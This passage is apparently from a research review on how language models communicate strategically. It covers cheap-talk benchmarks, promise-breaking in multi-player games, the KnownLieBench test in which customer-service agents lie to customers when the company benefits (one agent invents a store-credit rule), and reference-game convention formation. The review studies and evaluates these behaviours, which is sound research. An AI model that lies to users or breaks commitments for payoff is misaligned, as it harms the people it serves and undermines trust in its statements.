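Hasani Balyani and colleagues, whose decoder failure was described earlier, built their June 2026 benchmark on this game. They collected 39,569 messages from eight models at five levels of bias, including some follow-up conditions. Each prompt gave the sender the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The table compares the information in the messages with the most that the theory allows, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

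| Bias b | Most intervals in theory | Information in theory | Information in models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its outputs. The other models revealed less as the conflict of interest grew, the direction the theory predicts. But they still revealed far more than the ceiling, about 4.5 times as much at the largest bias.

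This is because the models' messages typically stated the true state plus their bias, rather than an interval. For example, a sender with a state of 0.30 and a bias of 0.04 would write 0.34. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias.

Senders with a larger bias state larger numbers, so in that sense the message does follow the incentive. The fall in information scores from 0.960 to 0.815 is weaker evidence than it looks. A sender that always added exactly b would lose no information as b grew, because the receiver could subtract it. The decline must therefore come from messages that departed from this rule, which could reflect inconsistency as easily as deliberate vagueness.

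The sender also gains nothing by adding the bias in this benchmark, because the receiver is the statistical decoder, which learns to subtract any constant the sender adds. The action ends up at ω, and the sender loses b², as it would have by telling the truth.

A trusting receiver, by contrast, would act on 0.34, and the sender would get exactly what it wanted. The prompt did not say whether the receiver knew about the bias, and no receiver ever replied, so a model had little basis for deciding which kind of receiver it faced. It is also unclear whether a bare "0.34" is a false claim about the state or a recommended action. Requiring a full sentence, such as "the state is 0.34", could settle this.

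The researchers also tested three framings of the prompt: a neutral one, an instruction for the sender to maximise its own payoff, and a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. The framings did not change the payoffs, so any difference between them would be due to prompt sensitivity. The difference between the payoff and honesty framings was negligible.

That is reassuring, but the information score is poorly suited to this comparison. A sender reveals everything whether it states ω or ω + b, so a model could switch from exaggeration to literal truth without changing its score. The 99.5% figure pools all three framings, so the models evidently did not switch at the smallest bias. Checking this for larger biases would require comparing the stated numbers separately for each framing.

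A model could also arrive at ω + b by adding two numbers from its prompt, without considering the receiver. The prompts contain both numbers, and the payoff-maximising version even says that the sender wants an action close to ω + b. Telling the sender that the receiver will subtract b from the message would help to test for this. A sender that reasons about its receiver should then add 2b, while one that only adds the numbers in its prompt should still add b.

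Each sender in this experiment sent only one message. The design can therefore test whether models respond to payoffs but not whether they respond to past interactions, and no model could adjust after its exaggeration failed.

### Ability without inclination

Models might reveal too much because they cannot work out the intervals, or because they can but don't. In one condition, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the sender the theoretical number of intervals, which helps distinguish these two explanations. Given this hint, a model that can work out the intervals should state them with the correct boundaries.

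The four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, often stated a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 ranged from 20% to 64%. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never stated a correct interval.

A correct answer might still come from memory, since the formula is a textbook result. In a further condition, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was too large by two. With b = 0.04 this means six intervals, and the first would need a negative length, (1 − 2.4)/6. Working through the problem should reveal the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated an interval from the true solution, despite the false number, in 9% to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly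 used the false number, with labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint could reflect either calculation or recall.

None of the reasoning models used the theoretical intervals without the hint, although they correctly stated both players' ideal actions in 41 of 45 comprehension questions. The researchers conclude that these models can communicate strategically but tend not to.

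The conclusion is fair but limited, and in this setting the propensity would have increased the sender's loss. Against the statistical receiver, a sender that reveals everything loses b², or 0.0016 when b = 0.04. A sender that uses the four intervals loses 0.0148, about nine times as much, because the receiver also makes errors within each interval. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness reduces the sender's loss.

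Such a setting would need a receiver that responds to the sender's strategy, or a penalty for stating a false number but not for stating a wide range. If the reasoning models still announced the truth plus their bias, the case that they lack the inclination would be much stronger.

### People also reveal more than the theory predicts

People also fail to match the theory, so such a failure does not set language models apart. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports that in laboratory games, senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the receivers'. But their messages were consistently more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports that 25 years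 of experiments support the prediction that information falls as interests diverge, but give little or no support to the more detailed prediction about what messages and actions look like.

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and a receiver that expects this believes every message. A sender that reasons one step beyond honesty exploits this trust by adding its bias and stating ω + b. A receiver that anticipates this subtracts the bias, and so on. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) again found overcommunication in a replication with Taiwanese participants, and sorted the participants by depth of reasoning based on their choices.

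Such a sender may not be naive about people, because exaggeration that fails against a calibrated program might still succeed against a human buyer. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* re-examined Cai and Wang's experiment and found that receivers' choices were biased, although in equilibrium senders should not be able to fool them on average.

Another explanation is that lying carries a penalty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added to Crawford and Sobel's model a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the message. Senders keep exaggerating because the receiver would discount an honest message too and conclude that the state was lower than it is.

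This looks a lot like the models' behaviour, and honesty training could be the source of the penalty for lying, but the size of the exaggeration is hard to explain this way. Suppose the penalty is k times the square of the lie. With the payoffs above, the sender exaggerates by about b/k, except near the ends of the range. This equals b only if k is 1, that is, if the sender's penalty for a lie of a given size equals its loss when the receiver's action is off by the same amount. It would be odd for models from several companies to share that value. A simpler explanation is that the models add two numbers from the prompt or expect the receiver to trust them.

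### Fixed promises, changing incentives

An experimenter can also fix the message and test whether the action follows the incentive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the April 2026 study of single-round games, Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models could not adapt them to the payoffs. Each model's gain from breaking its promise still varied within a game, because it depended on what the other players had announced.

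In their Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer earns nothing. A player who does not volunteer earns $1 if somebody else does, and loses $5 if nobody does. With five players there are ten scenarios, since the model has announced yes or no and zero to four others have announced yes. If the others keep their word, volunteering is better only when none of them has announced yes.

GPT-5-mini broke its promise in five of the ten scenarios, exactly the five where it would gain by doing so. Only the announcements changed between scenarios, while the rules and sentence structure stayed the same, so this is fairly clean evidence that its action followed the incentive. The much smaller Qwen3-30B broke its promise in only one of the ten, keeping it in four cases where it could have gained by breaking it.

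The five-player bill-splitting game shows why the rate of broken promises doesn't measure how a model responds to incentives. Ordering the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's own share of the bill, so the diner always gains by ordering it. GPT-5-mini ordered it in all ten scenarios and broke half its promises. Llama-3.3-70B broke a similar share, six out of ten, but ordered the cheap dish in nine scenarios. It broke every promise to order the expensive dish, which left it worse off each time.

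Every prompt gave the goal as maximising the final payout, which makes Llama's behaviour even more surprising. It makes GPT-5-mini's behaviour less troubling, because a model that breaks a promise for money is following its instructions. Removing this instruction would show how much of the promise-breaking depends on it and how much on the payoffs alone.

### Lying to customers when the company benefits

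Abstract games give exact predictions but have little in common with real sales conversations. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) presents a more realistic test called KnownLieBench. The model plays a customer-service agent whose company would rather not give customers what they are entitled to. The 112 cases cover eight areas, including refunds, security deposits, insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 cases the customer has a valid claim, and in the other 48 the agent should refuse.

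A false statement could be a mistake, so the benchmark begins with a knowledge check. Before the conversation, the same model is given the policy and the customer's record and asked whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. The prompt states that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. Only cases that the model answers correctly count towards its lying rate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) had already compared models' statements under pressure with their stated beliefs, but only in single statements, not conversations.

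The agent then talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns and ends by granting or withholding the remedy. Each case runs under three conditions:

- **Honest:** an internal note tells the agent to resolve the request accurately and according to policy.
- **Incentive only:** a private note says, for instance, that cash refunds will count against the agent's performance record. It does not mention lying.
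- **Instructed:** the note tells the agent to deny the entitlement and provides sample lies.

In one incentive-only case, a customer wanted a refund because a charging station had arrived without its power adapter. Llama-3.1-8B wrote privately that it needed to issue a refund "without giving in to their request". It then invented a rule that customers closing their accounts receive store credit.

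Eighteen models took part in more than 18,000 conversations. GPT-5.1 identified false claims, and a later section covers how the researchers validated its judgements. The table shows lying rates for five of the models. The honest column shows the average across three levels of customer trust, while the other two columns use only the middle level.

| Model | Honest | Incentive only | Instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
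| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 52.2% | 85.9% |

When the models had an incentive to lie but no instruction to, six of the eighteen lied in fewer than 5% of conversations at every level of trust, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. MiniMax-M2.7 is the clearest case here of a model that can lie but has little inclination to, because it lied readily when instructed but rarely for the company's benefit alone. GPT-5.5 did not lie even when instructed, but this does not show that it can't, because the instructed condition measures willingness to obey as well as ability.

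The knowledge check covers only the customer's entitlement. An agent that admits a refund is due but invents a processing fee has also made a false claim, and the check cannot show that it knew the fee was false. For the fifteen models with stored transcripts, the researchers therefore recalculated the lying rates, counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never disclosed the entitlement. The average rate under the incentive alone fell from 21.9% to 14.7%. That is still far above the honest condition, in which none of the sixteen models with published figures exceeded 2.1%.

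This is good evidence that the private note causes some models to lie, but weaker evidence that the payoff does, because the note changes other things besides the payoff. The refund version also tells the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation", which sets a goal and comes close to giving permission to lie. The honest note is a single sentence that asks for accuracy.

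A cleaner comparison would use the same note in every condition and change only whether a refund counted against the agent on its record, counted in its favour or had no effect. Varying the size of the penalty would help too. If agents lied more often when the penalty was larger, the payoff would be a much more plausible cause than the tone of the note.

### Could the agent see how much the customer trusted it?

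The researchers also varied how much the customer initially trusted the agent. A trusting customer tended to accept any plausible explanation, while a distrustful one often looked up the policy and objected. With the incentive alone, the average lying rate across the eighteen models stayed between about 24% and 25% at all three levels of trust.

Among the eleven models that lied often enough to compare, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. A lie normally counted as successful if the customer failed to detect it and the agent withheld the remedy. The detection rate was 72% with distrustful customers and 32% with trusting ones.

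The agents can be said to have failed to adapt to their audience only if they knew who their audience was. Trust was a hidden number between 0 and 1 that the program used to choose the customer's instructions, and the agent's prompt template has no field for it. The agent saw the policy, the customer's record, the conversation so far and a "session memory" whose contents the paper does not describe. Unless that memory revealed something, an agent could learn about the customer's trust only from the customer's replies. An agent that lied in its first message did so before seeing any reply to that message.

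The benchmark could also hide a response because it labels a whole conversation by whether it contains a lie. An agent that lies once but tells the truth after an objection gets the same label as one that keeps lying to the end. Comparing the agent's messages before and after the first objection would be more informative.

The starting differences in trust did not last long either. Each customer remembered earlier conversations over a series of fourteen cases, and trust carried over from one to the next. A detected lie reduced trust by 0.10 plus 0.45 times its current level, so a customer who started at 0.85 dropped to about 0.37 after catching one, well below the 0.60 at which customers became sceptical. For agents that lied often, most conversations in the trusting condition may have been with customers who no longer trusted them.

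Results for individual models are too noisy to help much. Qwen3.7-Max lied in 43.8% of conversations at medium trust and 29.7% at high trust. The difference could be real, but each figure comes from at most 64 conversations, so the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points even if the conversations were independent.

Even if the agent knew how much each customer trusted it, it might have had no reason to lie less to a distrustful one. Under the refund note, the agent is penalised for paying out cash but not for being caught lying. A failed lie leaves it no worse off than an honest refund, so an agent that cared only about its record would try the lie on every customer. A test of whether agents adapt to trust would need a penalty for being caught and a prompt that gives some sign of the customer's trust, such as a note that this customer checked the policy last time.

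## Shared goals: do messages get shorter as partners learn?

The laptop seller and its buyer may disagree about how good the battery should sound, but they share some goals. If the buyer orders the refurbished laptop with the scratched lid and faded keyboard, both benefit when the seller ships that one. By the third order, the buyer can probably just ask for "the scratched one". Psychologists have studied this kind of shortening since the 1960s. It is useful for testing language models because neither side gains by misleading the other, so a change in the messages is unlikely to reflect a change in honesty.

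### Why people shorten their messages

In a repeated reference game, a speaker and a listener see the same images in different orders. Only the speaker sees which image is the target. The speaker describes it, the listener picks an image, and both find out whether the pick was right. The same images return as targets over several rounds. Many experiments use tangrams, figures built from simple geometric shapes, because they have no standard names.

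Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) give a typical example in *From partners to populations*. A speaker starts with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, just writes "martini". Listeners usually become more accurate at the same time. The pair has formed a convention, a short expression that works because of what they have already said to each other. People who missed the earlier rounds often can't understand it.

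Hawkins and colleagues model the speaker as trading off clarity against effort:

U(u, o) = (1 − w) log L(o | u) − w c(u)

Here u is the message, o the target, L(o | u) the probability that the listener picks the target after reading the message, c(u) the message's length and w the weight on effort. The speaker is unsure what its words will mean to this listener. In one simulation there are two objects, and the speaker thinks each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning the other object. Using both words misleads the listener only if both mean the other object, which happens about 20% of the time (0.45²), compared with 45% for a single word. If the words conflict, the listener learns nothing, which is better than being misled. So the speaker starts with two words, becomes more confident in each after every correct pick, and soon needs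 only one.

In this model, messages get shorter because the speaker has evidence that the listener understands and because each word reduces the speaker's payoff. A language model can get the evidence from the history, but it faces a penalty for words only if the experimenter imposes one. If the penalty w is zero, the speaker has no reason to drop a word that might help. An agent that keeps sending long messages may therefore be responding sensibly to its payoffs.

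### Replacing the listener with a newcomer

Shorter messages could also come from habit, fatigue or practice at describing the images. The most important control is to replace the listener partway through. In a 1992 experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark, a newcomer took over as listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to longer descriptions, which fatigue alone would not explain, then shortened them again with the new partner.

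Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger version with 92 people in groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, always with the same four tangrams. The regression results imply that messages shrank by about 17% per round with a given partner and grew by about 54% when the partner changed. But the first description for each new partner was about 18% shorter than for the previous partner. Practice could explain this, or people may have come to expect others to understand the same labels. The researchers favour the second explanation because each group converged on a different set of labels.

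They also cite two older findings that count against practice as the main cause. People who described the same figures repeatedly for an imaginary partner didn't shorten their descriptions, and people whose listener kept making mistakes kept their descriptions long.

In a newcomer test with a language model, the experimenter should keep the transcript when the partner changes and add a notice that a new listener has joined. If the transcript is cleared, the speaker has no short labels to reuse, so a return to long messages proves little. The notice might itself prompt a fuller explanation. A good comparison would therefore use two versions, one saying that the newcomer has read all the earlier messages and the other that the newcomer has read none, since only the second newcomer needs the longer description.

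### What prompting could and could not produce

Most later work on language models starts from *Talk Less, Interact Better* by Hua and Artzi (2024). They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, in six-round games with four similar photographs. As speakers, the models wrote to a GPT-4 listener under four increasingly specific instructions.

| Instruction to the speaker | Result |
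|---|---|
| Basic rules only | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages over time; IDEFICS and LLaVA repeated themselves |
| Give enough information but no more, and consider how the need changes | Claude and, to a lesser extent, GPT-4 shortened their messages but kept changing the wording |
| Make messages shorter every trial | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened them but kept adding new words |
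| The same, plus reuse earlier words and keep the final short form | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude produced short, stable messages |

Hua and Artzi introduced the word novelty rate to measure stability. It is the number of words added or substituted since the last description of the same image, divided by the length of that earlier description. Deletions don't count, so when a human speaker shortened "dirty truck going to bridge" to "dirty truck", the rate was zero. For the same photograph, GPT-4 under the third instruction went from "bridge construction" to "overpass work" to "concrete mixer". Each change replaced both words, giving a rate of 1, so the listener had to work out each message afresh even though all three were short.

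A low novelty rate is not enough either. IDEFICS and LLaVA had very low rates because they kept copying their first message. Hua and Artzi also showed these two models transcripts of all 54 human games, along with altered versions in which the speaker repeated the first-round messages throughout. Both models assigned a higher probability to the repetitive version of every game.

The models did better as listeners. When GPT-4 read the human speakers' messages with the images reshuffled on every trial, its accuracy rose slightly, from 88.9% in the first round to 91.2% in the last. Without the history, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8%, presumably because short messages like "dirty truck" are harder to interpret without the earlier, longer versions. This control is good evidence that the earlier rounds helped, although the effect is small.

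In another version, the images appeared only once and kept their letter labels. GPT-4 and Claude eventually reached 100% accuracy, but a listener could do this by matching familiar phrases to letters without looking at the images. Models improved over the rounds even when the researchers blacked out every image. But when they showed the images under the wrong letters in the final round, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 27.3%, so it had not been relying on the letters alone.

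### Training models to form conventions

Hua and Artzi doubted that prompting was the solution, because the instructions that worked were specific to the game. Two studies in 2025 tried training instead.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used a program to find places in 2,000 television scripts where a character mentioned something again in fewer words, such as "the parade" after "the Seattle Christmas parade". They trained models to prefer the full form for first mentions and the short form for later ones. They also taught the models to write a special marker before mentioning something again.

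The models then played a game they had not trained on, in which the speaker describes everyday objects without naming them. From the first round to the sixth, Gemma-2-9B's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 14%. Accuracy rose too, and by the end the models were adding fewer than one new word per message. In one game, Gemma first described a kettle as "the metal thing with the handle that you put water in" and ended with "the pot".

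People's messages shortened to 17.3 characters, but this figure leaves out 35.5% of the human speakers. The researchers excluded these speakers because their wording kept changing in the second half of the game, which the researchers suspected meant they had misunderstood the instructions. That may be right, but the exclusion means the human benchmark describes people who form conventions rather than people in general.

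For this part of the training, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model, both based on Gemma-3-12B, and no human conversations. On each trial, the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed from each one. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over longer or failed ones.

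With human listeners, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while listeners' success increased by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success increased by 27%. When only success was rewarded, accuracy was high but didn't improve over the game, and messages became 7% longer. When only brevity was rewarded, messages were short, but accuracy was close to chance in photograph games with GPT-5-mini as the listener.

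The combined reward compared only descriptions written for the same trial, so it never directly rewarded messages for getting shorter over time. Messages presumably got shorter because short descriptions often failed early on but worked once the listener had seen earlier descriptions. This is fairly strong evidence that a penalty for words, together with a need to be understood, can produce conventions. But the penalty applied only during training, so the result doesn't show that a model will adjust when a prompt describes a new penalty. The speaker may also have learned a general habit of writing less in later rounds, which a newcomer test could detect.

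### Newer models learn without saying less

Tests published in 2026 show that more capable models still don't shorten their messages much on their own, but some learn from earlier rounds. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-5 described ten tangrams over five rounds, and partners took turns as speaker and listener.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last round | Words per description, first to last round |
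|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |

The GPT-5 agents became more accurate than the people and reused about twice as large a share of their words, but almost none of this learning was visible in the length of their messages. They also reused more of a description if it had succeeded than if it had failed, as we would expect if they were using the outcome as evidence. This is a correlation, however, and easily described images may produce both more successes and more stable wording. When GPT-5 described images to a person, its reuse did not detectably depend on whether the last description had worked. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 reached only about 70% accuracy.

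In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.2 agents matched pictures of baskets over four rounds. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, and their messages stayed long. This may be partly because the agents could reread the old messages but not see the old pictures, which makes it hard to know which basket an earlier phrase referred to. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) later included the old pictures, marked with right and wrong answers, and accuracy was high.

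High word reuse doesn't show that two agents learned from each other, since two copies of the same model may describe a shape in the same way. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by combining rounds from different pairs' finished games. They matched rounds about the same target at a similar stage, so both speakers had experience with the shape but not with each other. People's turns were far more likely to contain shared wording in real pairs than in these artificial ones, while about 98% of GPT-5's turns contained shared wording in both.

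This is a useful control, but the measure could hardly have shown a difference. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and almost any two descriptions that long will share a word or two. Games also ended as soon as an agent revealed the target's label, so agents described each piece only 1.72 times on average and had few chances to shorten their descriptions. And the researchers recombined finished games, so no agent had to respond to a newcomer.

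These tests go no further than GPT-5.5, and models released since may behave differently.

### Why an instruction to be brief imitates the result

The later study by Zeng and colleagues compared two speaker prompts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The first prompt's instruction was to be "concise but informative". The second's was to make descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and use only one or two words in later rounds. The second prompt cut the number of words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 used about five words per basket in the first round and fewer than three in the fifth. It reused its earlier wording and matched 97.5% of baskets correctly.

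Although this trend looks very much like human convention formation on a graph, the speaker could have produced it without learning anything about its partner. The prompt included the current round number and an instruction to shorten messages over the rounds, so the speaker could have simply written less as the number rose. To check this, an experimenter could delete the history but keep the round number and the instruction. If the fifth-round messages are just as short, the history did not cause the shortening.

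The forceful prompt also said that the partner had to wait half a second for every character. Responding to that delay could count as adaptation, but the prompt combined it with a direct order. Hua and colleagues also tried a milder prompt, which said that every token had a cost and that a shorter message was better if it was enough. Messages hardly shortened over the rounds. The models may still have responded to the stated cost by writing short messages from the start. Testing this would require comparing first-round messages with and without the stated cost.

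A model can still adapt when it is told to be brief. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short descriptions and make them shorter as the game went on, and it still reused more of a description after a success. But its human partners remained less accurate than people paired with each other, even though the messages were about as short. Studies should therefore report message length alongside accuracy and word reuse, and count every word that both partners write before the right pick. Otherwise, a two-word description that leads to three questions looks efficient. Lengths are also hard to compare across these studies, which variously counted words, tokens and characters, and harder still to compare across languages.

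The most direct test is to keep the instruction fixed and edit the history to change whether the listener understood, as described in the next section. A seller that has learned from its buyer should write "the scratched one" after two correct deliveries and a fuller description after two wrong ones.

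## Changing the past: recorded, edited and regenerated histories

The easiest way to look for adaptation is to let agents play many rounds and plot what they say in each one. If the laptop seller exaggerates in week one but not in week two, the plot will show the change but not which of the rival explanations is right. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one part of the past and keep the rest the same.

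### What a trend over rounds can show

Shi and colleagues reported how often three models broke commitments in each round of six repeated games. Five copies of one model played each game for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each combination of model and game 20 times. The table shows eight of the 18 combinations. In the public goods game, players put some of their 5 tokens into a pool, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and splits equally. In El Farol, a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the players go. In the Tragedy of the Commons, players share a lake that collapses if they catch too many fish.

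| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, El Farol | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
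| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Volunteer's Dilemma | 98% | 41% | 59% | 70% |

The researchers describe four patterns: stable deception, a rapid fall, a gradual fall and a rise, which occurred only for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama's results in that game fit none of these, because its deception rate dropped from 98% to 41% and then rose to 70%.

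Agents can break fewer commitments by changing what they announce or what they do, and their payoffs help to show which changed. In the public goods game, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. Claude's agents earned 5.00 in the first round, so they contributed nothing despite announcing that they would contribute. By the tenth round they earned 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about two tokens. GPT-5.2's agents also became more honest, but they earned only 5.03 in the tenth round, so they were still contributing almost nothing. Since they kept 95% of their commitments, they must mostly have announced that they would not contribute. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents earned about 2.00 in every round, which is the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish, so only their announcements changed.

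These trends rule out a habit of saying the same thing in every round. But Shi and colleagues concede that the prompt, rather than learning, could have caused the rapid falls.

This could happen through the prompts. The agents' trust scores and notes first enter the planning prompt in the second round, when Claude's rate of breaking commitments falls from 100% to 6%. The scoring instructions define the top score as "reliably follows through", which could make an agent think about honesty regardless of what its partners had done. A simple check would be to add neutral notes to the first-round prompt. If commitment breaking fell before anyone had played, the notes would be the likely cause.

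The planning prompt contains only the latest note about each partner, not the whole transcript, so it hardly grows after the second round. Drift caused by a lengthening prompt is therefore a less likely explanation for GPT-5.2's rise in the Volunteer's Dilemma than it would be if the model reread it all.

### Six ways to change the history

An experimenter can change an agent's past in several ways, each of which can exclude a different explanation.

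| Change | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the history | The instructions and payoffs alone produce the behaviour | Whether content or length matters |
| Shuffle the order of rounds | The agent responds only to vocabulary, length or totals | Which event matters |
| Swap in another dyad's history | Any history of this length and style would have the same effect | Which of the many differences matters |
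| Reverse one past action | Some other event caused the response | Whether the agent noticed that the record no longer fits together |
| Use a scripted partner | The partner's changing behaviour caused the difference | How the agent treats a partner that adapts |
| Show the same facts as a table or as prose | The response depends on one layout | Layouts that nobody tried |

Removing the history works best as a test when everything else stays the same. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) did this outside games, with models that revised a text after a program reported its errors. Once a model was stuck in a loop, it continued from the same draft and error report, either with or without the earlier drafts in view. In a pilot with 60 such cases, deleting the earlier drafts raised the share of continuations that escaped the loop from 10.0% to 66.7%. At most 5% of continuations succeeded in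 either condition, so a large effect of history on behaviour need not mean a large effect on success.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds of a game agents could see, from none to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds and in 20.6% when it could see 80.

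A longer history contains more events and more text. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues kept the prompt the same length but replaced the visible history with an invented one full of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so length alone had not caused the decline. But the history normally includes the agent's own moves as well as its partners'. If the invented history replaced both, the agent could have cooperated just by copying what appeared to be its own past moves. Changing only the partners' moves would test this.

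Shuffling past rounds changes their order but keeps the totals the same. Suppose one buyer caught the seller exaggerating in week one and has been satisfied for the four weeks since, while another was satisfied for four weeks and has just caught the seller exaggerating. The tallies are identical, but a seller that adapts might well be more careful with the second buyer. The experimenter should move whole rounds, so that no complaint comes before the claim it refers to, and recalculate any running totals. If shuffling has no effect, the agent may still be adapting, since sometimes only the tally matters.

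A history from another pair in the same round is about the right length and reads naturally. The experimenter can present it as the agent's own past or say that it belongs to a different pair. A seller that reacts only to the vocabulary may respond the same way in both cases, as with the complaint about another shop's laptop.

Reversing an action causes problems if the record later describes reactions to it. The most recent action is the safest to reverse, because nobody has responded to it yet, but the experimenter still has to correct the points.

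*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presented the history of a game as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, and ran each condition 30 times. The largest gap in cooperation between any two versions was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 13.8 points, but this was not statistically significant, so we can't tell whether Gemini is sensitive to the format.

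Small gaps like these suggest that the format has little effect on the overall level of cooperation. They don't show that the agent responds to a defection equally strongly in both formats. Testing that would require giving the agent two different histories in each format, as in the earlier table-and-prose example.

### What replay and regenerated play measure

Once the experimenter has edited the history, there are two ways to continue. In replay, the agent gives only its next response, so the result is the difference

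P(m | I, u, h′) − P(m | I, u, h)

where h is the recorded history and h′ the edited one. In regenerated play, the game continues from each version, and the experimenter compares everything that follows. The result then includes the partner's reactions, the agent's reactions to those, and so on.

Suppose replay shows that being caught lowers the seller's chance of exaggerating the next week from 60% to 20%. When the game continues, the seller's honesty regains the buyer's trust, and the buyer stops timing the battery. By week five, the seller exaggerates 55% of the time, so the effect has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 5. Replay better measures whether the seller responds to being caught, but regenerated play is a better guide to what the buyer will experience.

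Interaction can also make a persona's effect larger. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two versions of the same persona. The choice of version changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted partners: one that copied the agent's last move, one that chose at random, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, it changed cooperation by 75 points. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the increase may occur because changing both agents' personas changes two prompts instead of one.

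Replay can also mislead, because an edited history may be one the agent would never have produced. For example, an agent that always tells the truth might behave oddly after reading a record of its own lies. Regenerated play avoids this problem after the first edited round, but the two versions soon differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute a later message to any one event.

### Do messages make agents steadier?

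Lorè and colleagues used both methods in September 2026 to study whether talking makes agents stick with one action. They ran 19,200 pairs of agents, 100 for each combination of four small models, four games, six cover stories and the presence or absence of messages. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. With messages, each agent wrote one short sentence before seeing the other's, then chose action A or B.

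On average, agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, agents switched significantly less often in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, and significantly more often in five.

Most of this change came from two models. Switching fell by 83.2 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 73.5 points in Granite 3.3 8B, both of which had been switching more than nine times out of ten. It fell by 14.5 points in Gemma 2 9B and by 8.3 points in Falcon 3 7B.

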